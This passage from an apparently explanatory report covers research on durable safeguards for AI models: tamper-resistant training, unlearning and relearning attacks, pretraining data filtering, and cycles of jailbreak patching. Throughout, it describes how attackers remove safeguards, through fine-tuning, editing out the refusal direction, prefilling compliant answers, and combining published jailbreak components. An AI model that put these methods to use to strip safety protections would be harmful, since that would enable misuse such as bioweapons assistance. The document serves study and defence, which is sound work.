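θ ← θ − η(λ_TR × g_TR + λ_retain × g_retain)

The learning rate η sets the size of the change. For biosecurity, the paper sets λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1, and repeats the cycle from step 2 onwards 750 times.

Each update therefore penalises the success of the attack that preceded it. The result depended heavily on how the penalty measured success. Earlier work had maximised the attacker's loss. In TAR's experiments, this taught the model to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding the model for spreading its guesses evenly eventually blocked the attack over all 64 steps.

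TAR did well in its original tests on hazardous knowledge. The team used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before tampering and averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Four other defences ended between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a large loss for a model meant for general use. A version that protected refusals did much less well. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

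### Repeating the tests

Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks on the published RepNoise model, changing only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker needs only one successful run, so the attacker's best result matters more than the average.

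TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks had no effect and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, every attack exceeded 60% accuracy at least once. Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks more reliable, and a modest change to the training schedule made them more reliable still. The researchers traced much of TAR's resistance to a burst of instability at the start of the original attacks, which a smoother start avoided. Training on the harmless text that TAR's developers had used to preserve general ability also brought back much of the restricted knowledge, so an attacker may not need hazardous data.

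Qi and colleagues also found damage that the original evaluation had missed. The TAR model's score on GSM8K maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered questions like "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects. On one test, the share it answered rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusals.

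These models' published weights did not change between the two sets of tests. The cost of attacking them fell because other people worked out how to train them, which is the kind of decay C(t) describes.

Later comparisons support this. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked ten earlier defences at several learning rates and counted the training steps until the model scored above 60% on the biosecurity questions. At the highest rate, RepNoise lasted about 33 steps and TAR about 66, compared with 10 for a model with no defence. At the lowest rate, the model protected by TAR still scored only 31% after 510 steps, so a team that tested only at that rate would have judged TAR a success. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the best resistance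 confirmed by outside testing is several hundred steps, although developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They applied each of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) separately to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. They then fine-tuned every defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

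StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful their answers were for harmful requests. All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they began, by 0.372 on average. In most runs, the increase came during the first pass through the data. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

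The result was less uniform than the count of 72 suggests, because the smallest increase was only 0.022. Some attacks also damaged the model they were meant to exploit. The table shows four of the runs with defended models, all at the highest learning rate. Capability is the average accuracy on four general tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
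| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, because it produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, made the attack somewhat less worthwhile, though probably not enough to discourage anyone. The attacked Qwen3 model did about as well as guessing on four-option questions, so the attacker gained little of value.

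VAA on Zephyr is the only defence that clearly held. VAA trains the model to keep refusing under small changes to its weights, with extra emphasis on the safety examples it currently handles worst. But the VAA version of Zephyr scored only 0.425 on capability at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so the developer had already given up much of the model's usefulness. The attack was also limited to three passes, and Zloczower and colleagues do not claim that VAA would survive a longer one.

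The experiment has other gaps. Each combination was run only once, all the attacks used the same dataset, and none of the six defences works mainly by removing harmful information. RepNoise, which works that way, had already failed when Qi and colleagues tested it.

### Attacks that need no training

All these defences are designed against attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks that take less work than fine-tuning on models protected by TAR and SEAM. One edits the weights to suppress the internal direction associated with refusal. The other writes the opening of a compliant answer and makes the model continue from there. Nobody had tested either attack systematically against these defences. Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of harmful requests.

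TAR resisted the attack better than SEAM. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, editing out refusal succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests with SEAM, not far below the rates for ordinary refusal training, and on 26% to 62% with TAR. These figures favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. Ten variants chosen in advance still achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average.

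SEAM is weak here because its trap damages the model when someone trains it on harmful examples, and an attacker who doesn't train the model never sets off the trap. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three other models, one of which also had a self-destructive safeguard.

A developer can add these attacks to the ones it trains against. Kuo and colleagues did this with the editing attack and lowered success rates by 10% to 20%. The reduction is useful, but the training prepares the model only for attacks the developer already knows about.

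### Can any safeguard in released weights last?

These failures suggest a general argument, which draws mainly on the account that Zloczower and colleagues give of their results:

1. The defender commits to a safeguard before release and cannot change it afterwards.
2. The attacker then studies the released model and chooses how much to spend.
3. The harmful capability is still in the model, behind the safeguard.
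4. The defender built the safeguard for a limited attacker, and nothing enforces those limits after release.

The four premises seem to imply that no safeguard inside released weights can last, in the sense that some budget is enough to remove it. Casper and colleagues accept a version of this conclusion: with enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards. The premises don't show that the budget is small, however. If removing a safeguard cost as much as training a new model, all four premises could be true and the safeguard would still be worth having. The argument also shows that C(t) can only fall after release.

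A developer can delay its commitment by releasing a model in stages, which is the best reply to the claim that the defender must move first. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the early stages, a developer can learn from real attacks and repair the model while it still controls every copy. Other proposals would restrict the model permanently, for example by keeping some layers on the developer's servers, tying the model to approved hardware, or encrypting it. Casper and colleagues note that these are not open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. The available tools for computing on encrypted models also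 handle only tens of millions of weights, and large models have thousands of times more. Staged release is an improvement, but the developer can no longer repair every copy once it publishes the full weights.

Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which excludes many people. This is a strong objection, and whether making attacks harder is protection enough depends on who the likely attackers are and how long the protection has to last. Present defences don't make attacks very expensive, though. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting harmful examples may not be hard either, since Tse and colleagues cite research in which a safety-trained model could itself be prompted to produce them. And one capable attacker can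 publish a modified copy for everyone else, so a defence has to withstand the best-resourced attacker willing to share.

The premise about capability is false if the developer really has removed the capability, or never let the model acquire it. RepNoise was an attempt at removal, and data filtering denies the premise more directly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that even complete removal does not guarantee slow recovery. Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, which receives an input X equal to either −1 or +1 and gives the output aX. The harmful task is to reproduce X. At release a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss on the harmful task is

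½(a − 1)²

At a = 0, the model contains no information about the answer. But the gradient there is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then performs the task perfectly.

A toy model doesn't show that real models are this fragile. In the same work, Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from a small language model, and relearning it took 280 steps. After they rewrote the weights in a form that gave exactly the same outputs, relearning took only 25 steps. This was a single comparison, and they accept that removing information can slow an attack in practice. But the result means that the argument doesn't need its premise about existing capability, as long as the attacker can restore the capability within budget.

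The last premise, that defenders prepare for a limited attacker, may not matter if protection extends beyond the attacks used in training. TAR's developers simulated attacks of 64 steps and reported that it resisted many attacks of 500 steps, but other researchers later found settings that broke it. SpecDef, a defence that involves no simulated attacker, is a stronger objection. Rosati and colleagues developed it in their work on how quickly training reaches its goal. They multiplied some of the stretching factors inside the model's layers by a large number, then added layers that cancel the effect so that the model's answers stayed the same. This curves the loss so sharply that an ordinary training step overshoots, while a safe step is too small to teach the model anything. They proved that this slows a wide class of training methods. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain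 an eight-billion-weight Llama model on the restricted biology wrecked its language ability.

SpecDef has two serious limits. It slows all training, including the harmless kind, so it fails the condition that people should still be able to adapt the model. It also depends on the attacker not understanding it. Rosati and colleagues proved that if the largest stretching factor is M, an attacker who knows how the defence works can reduce it to

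M^(1/k)

by working with a model about k times as large. A factor of 10,000 falls to 100 if the attacker doubles the size of the model, and to 10 with a model four times as large. The defender can choose a much bigger M at little cost, but the attacker's cost rises only with its logarithm. The proof covers any defence that works by slowing training through the size of these factors. It leaves room for a defence that works some other way, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that future research should look for one.

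## Unlearning dangerous knowledge and leaving it out of training

A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it has learned the answer but refuses to give it, because later training removed the answer, or because it never learned the answer. Most tamper-resistant safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. If unlearning or data filtering works, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which should be harder than unlocking what is already there.

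### Telling suppression from absence

A model that hides an answer and a model that lacks it may get the same score on an ordinary test. Further training on material that doesn't contain the answer can reveal the difference. If a model can't give the year of a treaty but gives it correctly after being fine-tuned on recipes, the year must already have been in its weights, because the recipes couldn't have supplied it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same standard. Harmless fine-tuning should not bring back forgotten material in a model retrained without it, but it tends to do so in an unlearned model.

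In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test that Deeb and Roger devised in 2024. They split a set of facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one helps as little as possible with guessing the other, and unlearn both. Then they fine-tune the model on the larger group, 80% of the facts, and ask it about the other 20%. If it answers those correctly, it is mostly using knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, recovery rates for leading unlearning methods exceeded 88%.

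The test only works if the training material leaves out the answers, since the model could otherwise learn them from that material. A failure to recover the knowledge is also weaker evidence than a recovery, since a better attack might have succeeded.

In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish true forgetting from behavioural suppression and from a partial weakening of the model's internal traces of the knowledge. A model has truly forgotten something if it is equivalent to one retrained without the material. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves this.

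### How the main methods work

One group of methods penalises correct answers. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, and gradient ascent lowers it. If π(x) is the probability of a text x, gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = the average of log π(x) over the texts to forget.

This loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing until the model breaks down on other subjects as well. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake:

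L_NPO = −(2/β) × the average of log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

Here π₀(x) is the probability the original model assigned to the text, β is a setting, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Once π(x) is far below π₀(x), the value of σ is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the push to lower π(x) fades.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity instead. It minimises

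L_RMU = the average over the texts to forget of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

The sum runs over the tokens t in a text. h(t) is the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer of the model, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets its size. Training pulls the activity for every token of dangerous text towards the same meaningless pattern, so the later layers receive little useful information. Another term keeps the activity on harmless text close to its original values.

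### Why relearning is fast

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, measured how little fine-tuning it takes to undo unlearning. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, originally answered 64.3% of the biology questions in the WMDP test correctly. RMU lowered that to 30.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on 1,600 Wikipedia passages, in 200 steps of eight passages each, was enough to restore the original score. The same happened with a second unlearning method, ELM.

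Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. They recorded the internal activity of a Llama model with eight billion weights as it processed the text it was meant to forget, and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. These directions represent patterns that many texts share. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The many minor directions, which hold details specific to particular texts, changed little during unlearning but were harder to restore.

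Their theory gives the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction k after T training steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × T)

σ_k² is the variance of the activity along that direction, and c is a constant. Suppose the attacker reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction in some number of steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same steps reverse only about 2%. The formula treats training as if it were linear, so it is a guide to the pattern more than a forecast. It may also explain why Wikipedia articles can restore knowledge of virology, since training on almost any text uses the dominant directions.

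### Attempts at sturdier unlearning

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is meant to flatten the loss landscape. Like the defences that protect a neighbourhood around the released weights, it trains the model against the worst nearby change to its weights. When Xiao and colleagues added SAM to several unlearning methods, it reduced relearning only slightly and inconsistently, and the gains often came with a loss of general ability.

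The paper's own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the model's activity before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to work on the minor ones. The paper combines MCU with two earlier methods. MLP Breaking trains certain layers to give outputs unrelated to their original ones, and CIR removes the dominant directions from each training update. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, and on a test of general knowledge, where it scored 65.1%. The relearning attack in the table is the one that withholds the answers.

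| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The full combination is a large improvement. On the biology questions, it kept accuracy after relearning to 26.4%, close to guessing. But MCU hardly helped when added to RMU alone, and CIR accounts for most of the gain in the table. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after the attack, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of the narrowing came from higher accuracy before the attack.

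These results show that the old knowledge became harder to restore, but not how long the model would resist an attacker who has the missing facts and trains it on them directly. Xiao and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks or weight compression, which can by itself restore unlearned knowledge.

Other recent methods do less well when the attacker trains on the forgotten material itself. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method becomes less effective after a single pass through that material. Models treated with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearn the material more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but still fall short of a model retrained without it.

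### Re-applying a saved update

A provider that keeps the weights may not need unlearning to survive fine-tuning, if it can cheaply repeat the unlearning afterwards. McKinney and colleagues' method, K-FADE, suits this well. It changes the weights θ in a few large steps of the form

θ ← θ + η × G⁻¹ × g

The gradient g points in the direction that most reduces the model's knowledge of the dangerous text, and η sets the length of the step. G is a table of how strongly changes to the weights would alter the model's output on text it should still handle well. Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the step in directions that would alter that output more. The number of entries in the full table is the square of the number of weights, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

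Eight such steps lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while its general knowledge score fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. K-FADE's unlearning held up somewhat better than that of RMU and ELM after training on Wikipedia text. But 200 steps of training on ordinary virology and biology papers restored nearly all the lost performance, and McKinney and colleagues don't recommend K-FADE as a defence for open-weight models.

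A provider can save the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, then add it to a model that a customer has fine-tuned:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

If unlearning lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.47, and the weight is 0.52 after the customer's training, the repair subtracts the same 0.03 again, setting it to 0.49. This takes one addition per weight and no new training. The repair restored part of the unlearning effect, even in models fine-tuned directly on the dangerous documents, and worked better for K-FADE than for RMU or ELM.

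Reapplying a saved update is about as easy as upkeep gets, but like the repairs to refusal training, it has to be repeated after every round of fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues tested it after only 200 steps of fine-tuning, and the update may work less well after months of further development.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of leaving dangerous knowledge out of training. It filtered material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, using harmless proxy topics such as laboratory techniques in virology.

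The filter has two stages. The first kept every training document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on these topics. More than 90% of the training documents passed this stage. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents scored the rest, and those above a threshold were discarded. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

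The researchers trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they screened the data for the first 500 billion with the list of terms alone, which removed about 8.4% of the documents, many of them harmless. The data for the last 50 billion included more specialised material. For one version, they kept this strict rule, which removed 9.4% of the documents. For the other, they added the classifier, which reduced the share removed to 5%.

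Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading. On hazardous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, perhaps by picking up on clues in the wording. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed those that other models could answer from the options alone.

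To attack the models, the team fine-tuned them on the same 24,453 documents for two passes, up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the best defences added after training, though they did eventually learn the material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use 305 million tokens as an upper estimate for recovering the lost performance and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100.

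Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. But an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles internal activity much as RMU does, quickly regained its knowledge. We would expect this if filtering had left the knowledge out and circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

Filtering did not work when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with a particular scientific abstract and hard without it. The filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interferes with the processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from, so the two methods complement each other. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

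O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the filtered documents with false ones, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often improved the models' scores. They accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they expect attackers to find good training data harder to get, because the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody has yet measured how good an attacker's data has to be.

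### Finer filters and larger models

A filter that removes whole documents discards useful text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. They identified medical tokens with a classifier and replaced each one with a blank symbol during training.

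Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The researchers could still teach a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, and it learned this better than an unfiltered model, probably because it only had to recognise unfamiliar words.

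The figures for fine-tuning were less impressive. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. The more than tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance* therefore doesn't hold for every filter and every test.

It is also unclear whether a larger model helps the defender against fine-tuning. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models recovered with a smaller share of their original training compute. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, and the larger models needed a larger share of their training tokens to recover. However, they gave every model the same amount of original training, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more,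 so the shares are hard to compare.

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Casper and colleagues cite research that found one form of filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and note that developers often don't publish how much they filtered. They read the evidence as showing that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and does not work well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

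### Knowledge in removable parts

A filter strict enough to catch nearly all dangerous text also removes a lot of harmless text. Developers can instead let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to a part of the model that they can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

The developer reserves some of the network's weights for the dangerous subject before training. When the model trains on text labelled dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can change any weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

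SGTM has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. A dangerous document that a filter misses changes weights throughout the model. Shilov and colleagues found that under SGTM, such documents mostly changed the reserved weights, apparently because those weights already handled the subject. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

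They then trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove biology. Relearning it took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. It took 85 million tokens when only biology articles had been filtered out of the training data, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and environmental science had been filtered out too. SGTM therefore resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. Its main benefit was a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, though it needed about 6% more computing to learn the general material.

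Another advantage, according to Maiwald and colleagues, is that one training run can produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The complete model needs the same protection as any other dangerous model.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Further training puts the hazardous knowledge into designated experts that a developer can remove, and trains the other experts to work without them. Any hazardous knowledge already in the other experts is supposed to fade because general training no longer reinforces it. The method starts with a trained network that already has this knowledge spread through it, so it needs the same relearning tests as unlearning.

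### Is absence the only protection that lasts?

Unlearning is so easily undone that leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is nearly the only safeguard worth having against accidents. A customer who fine-tunes a model on legal contracts could accidentally undo its refusal training or unlearning, but can't restore knowledge that is in neither the model nor the contracts.

The claim is much weaker for attackers who have the missing material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether actively suppressing knowledge could add protection beyond leaving it out of training. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, then trained models of up to about one billion weights on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then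 measured how many tokens of medical research papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

At the largest size, filtering alone lasted 0.10 million tokens, while filtering with suppression lasted 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For the smallest models, the ratio was three. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the figure only from 0.10 million to 0.15 million, so the timing of suppression seems to matter a great deal. General ability fell only slightly, though the models also became somewhat worse at biology.

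Suppressing knowledge protected better than leaving it out of training, so absence is not the best possible protection. How fast a model learns a subject depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what it already knows, as Rosati and colleagues argued with their one-weight model. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their method changes the arrangement of the weights or what the model knows.

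Their result doesn't show that suppression is durable either. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's original training, and every model they tested reached the unfiltered level within the attack budget. When they continued the attack, a token-filtered model eventually did as well as the suppressed one on medical questions, so it was equally hard to restore. They also used medicine only as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained each model once.

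The figures for filtering alone range from 0.10 million tokens in this work to 85 million for Shilov and colleagues' biology filter and as many as 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments used different models, subjects, filters and definitions of recovery. Learning to predict research papers partly means picking up their style, which is probably quicker than learning to answer questions about hazardous techniques. A developer can't assume that a filtering figure from one experiment applies to another model.

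Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is therefore the only protection in this section that survives ordinary retraining, but it doesn't make it expensive to retrain a model on that knowledge deliberately. The attacker's cost C(t) depends mostly on getting the missing material and much less on computing, so it falls when somebody publishes a suitable dataset.

### Looking it up or working it out

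An attacker can also connect a filtered model to a search engine without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues gave models questions with the abstract attached, and the results suggest that this works if the information is online and the model can understand it. They argue that such a model gives an attacker little extra help, because a person who can use the search engine could have read the same pages. This argument is convincing for a model that only repeats what it finds, but less so for one that can read fifty papers, notice which of them conflict and apply them to the attacker's problem.

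The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter the model's training data and keep the sensitive material in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. The filtering would need no upkeep, but someone would have to keep deciding which users to trust and keep everyone else out of the database.

A capable model might also use the remaining training data to reconstruct what was left out. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem and cite research in which language models inferred facts that no single training document stated. Small fragments can be enough for a model to start learning a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

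The protein models give the most direct measurement. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models' predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, its correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The models trained without any viral proteins still improved by 0.071, or 36% as much, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). They had learned something about viruses from the proteins of other organisms. The filter greatly reduced performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.

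Filtering still held back the larger models more than the smaller ones, because the unfiltered models improved faster. But the filtered models' scores also rose with size, so a filter that keeps one generation of models below a fixed level of dangerous ability may not do so for the next, even if it removes exactly the same documents. Widening the filter would remove more general knowledge, and in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, removing three neighbouring subjects as well as biology made relearning only about 8% slower.

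## Finding and patching jailbreaks

Changing what a model learned in pretraining requires retraining it, but a developer that serves a model can replace the safety classifiers around it within days or weeks. Developers can therefore fix jailbreaks of served models after release, but they have to keep doing so for the protection to last.

### From a report to a new classifier

The cycle starts when someone finds a jailbreak. This may be a researcher, a tester paid by the developer, or an attacker whose requests show up in the developer's records. The developer's staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak, checking whether it works repeatedly, which harmful requests it works on, and how useful the answers are. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government do the same with reported jailbreaks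 and try variants of each attack on other companies' models.

Next, the developer retrains the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this step for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A "constitution", separate from the one for Claude's own behaviour, lists what the classifier should block and allow. Staff produce training examples from these rules, retrain the classifier and check that it still catches harmful requests before deploying it. A repair can change the rules, the examples or both.

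The cycle can also fail at the start, because someone who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws.

Much of the cycle can run automatically. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier (1.7 billion weights) that screens live conversations. A second system monitors the same traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and for harmful subjects the classifier doesn't yet cover. After a confirmed failure, AI agents prepare an updated classifier, and the paper follows six rounds of these updates. Automation reduces the work of upkeep, but somebody still has to keep the system running.

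### One technique or a whole class

The narrowest patch blocks one particular prompt, which does little against somebody who understands why the prompt worked. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (a test of commercial models by the nonprofit FAR.AI), Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected companies to have patched the exact prompts that circulate online, so they wrote a new version of each based on the same idea. Combinations of these new versions still worked on two of the four leading models they compared.

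A defence can stop a whole class of jailbreaks by removing the weakness they share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this. An earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers found two families of attack that exploited this separation, since an answer can look harmless without the request. Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request as the model writes.

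Two later versions need less computing. In one, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The other uses a probe for the first screening, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The final system needs 3.5% as much computing as the one with separate classifiers.

Anthropic had testers look for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts jailbreaks that worked on more than five of the eight. A jailbreak worked on a question if the answer scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer.

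| System | Jailbreaks found | Test queries | Jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four jailbreaks instead of one, a difference that could be chance. The team also changed the model behind the classifiers between some of the tests, and at one point changed the questions and rewards. Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions provide stronger evidence. Testers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found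 none against the last two systems, although experts outside the programme broke the two-stage system using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Training on known attacks can help a model resist harmful requests it has never seen. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models resist jailbreaks, fine-tuned older models on known attacks. Attack success fell by 27.9% on a standard set of harmful requests and by 26.1% on a new set that had little overlap with it. These results don't imply similar protection against new attack techniques.

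Patching can also teach a model to refuse prompts because of their form rather than the harmful request inside them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. MLCommons expects companies to train models to refuse prompts that resemble known jailbreaks, and may test separately whether a model is reacting to the form or the request. A model that had learned only to distrust odd formatting would do well on old attacks, but it would miss a plainly worded new one and refuse harmless prompts that look unusual.

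### Why an unchanged classifier gets weaker

If a developer stops patching a classifier, attacks on it get cheaper, because people can copy a known jailbreak without the skill needed to find a new one. Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour takes seven hours to find a jailbreak, for a total of $1,400. Once somebody posts it online, the next attacker pays almost nothing to use it until the developer blocks it.

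Attackers can also combine published ideas. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, far too many for a developer to block one at a time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the test, estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

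Software now does much of the searching for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs less expertise and can run it again after each patch.

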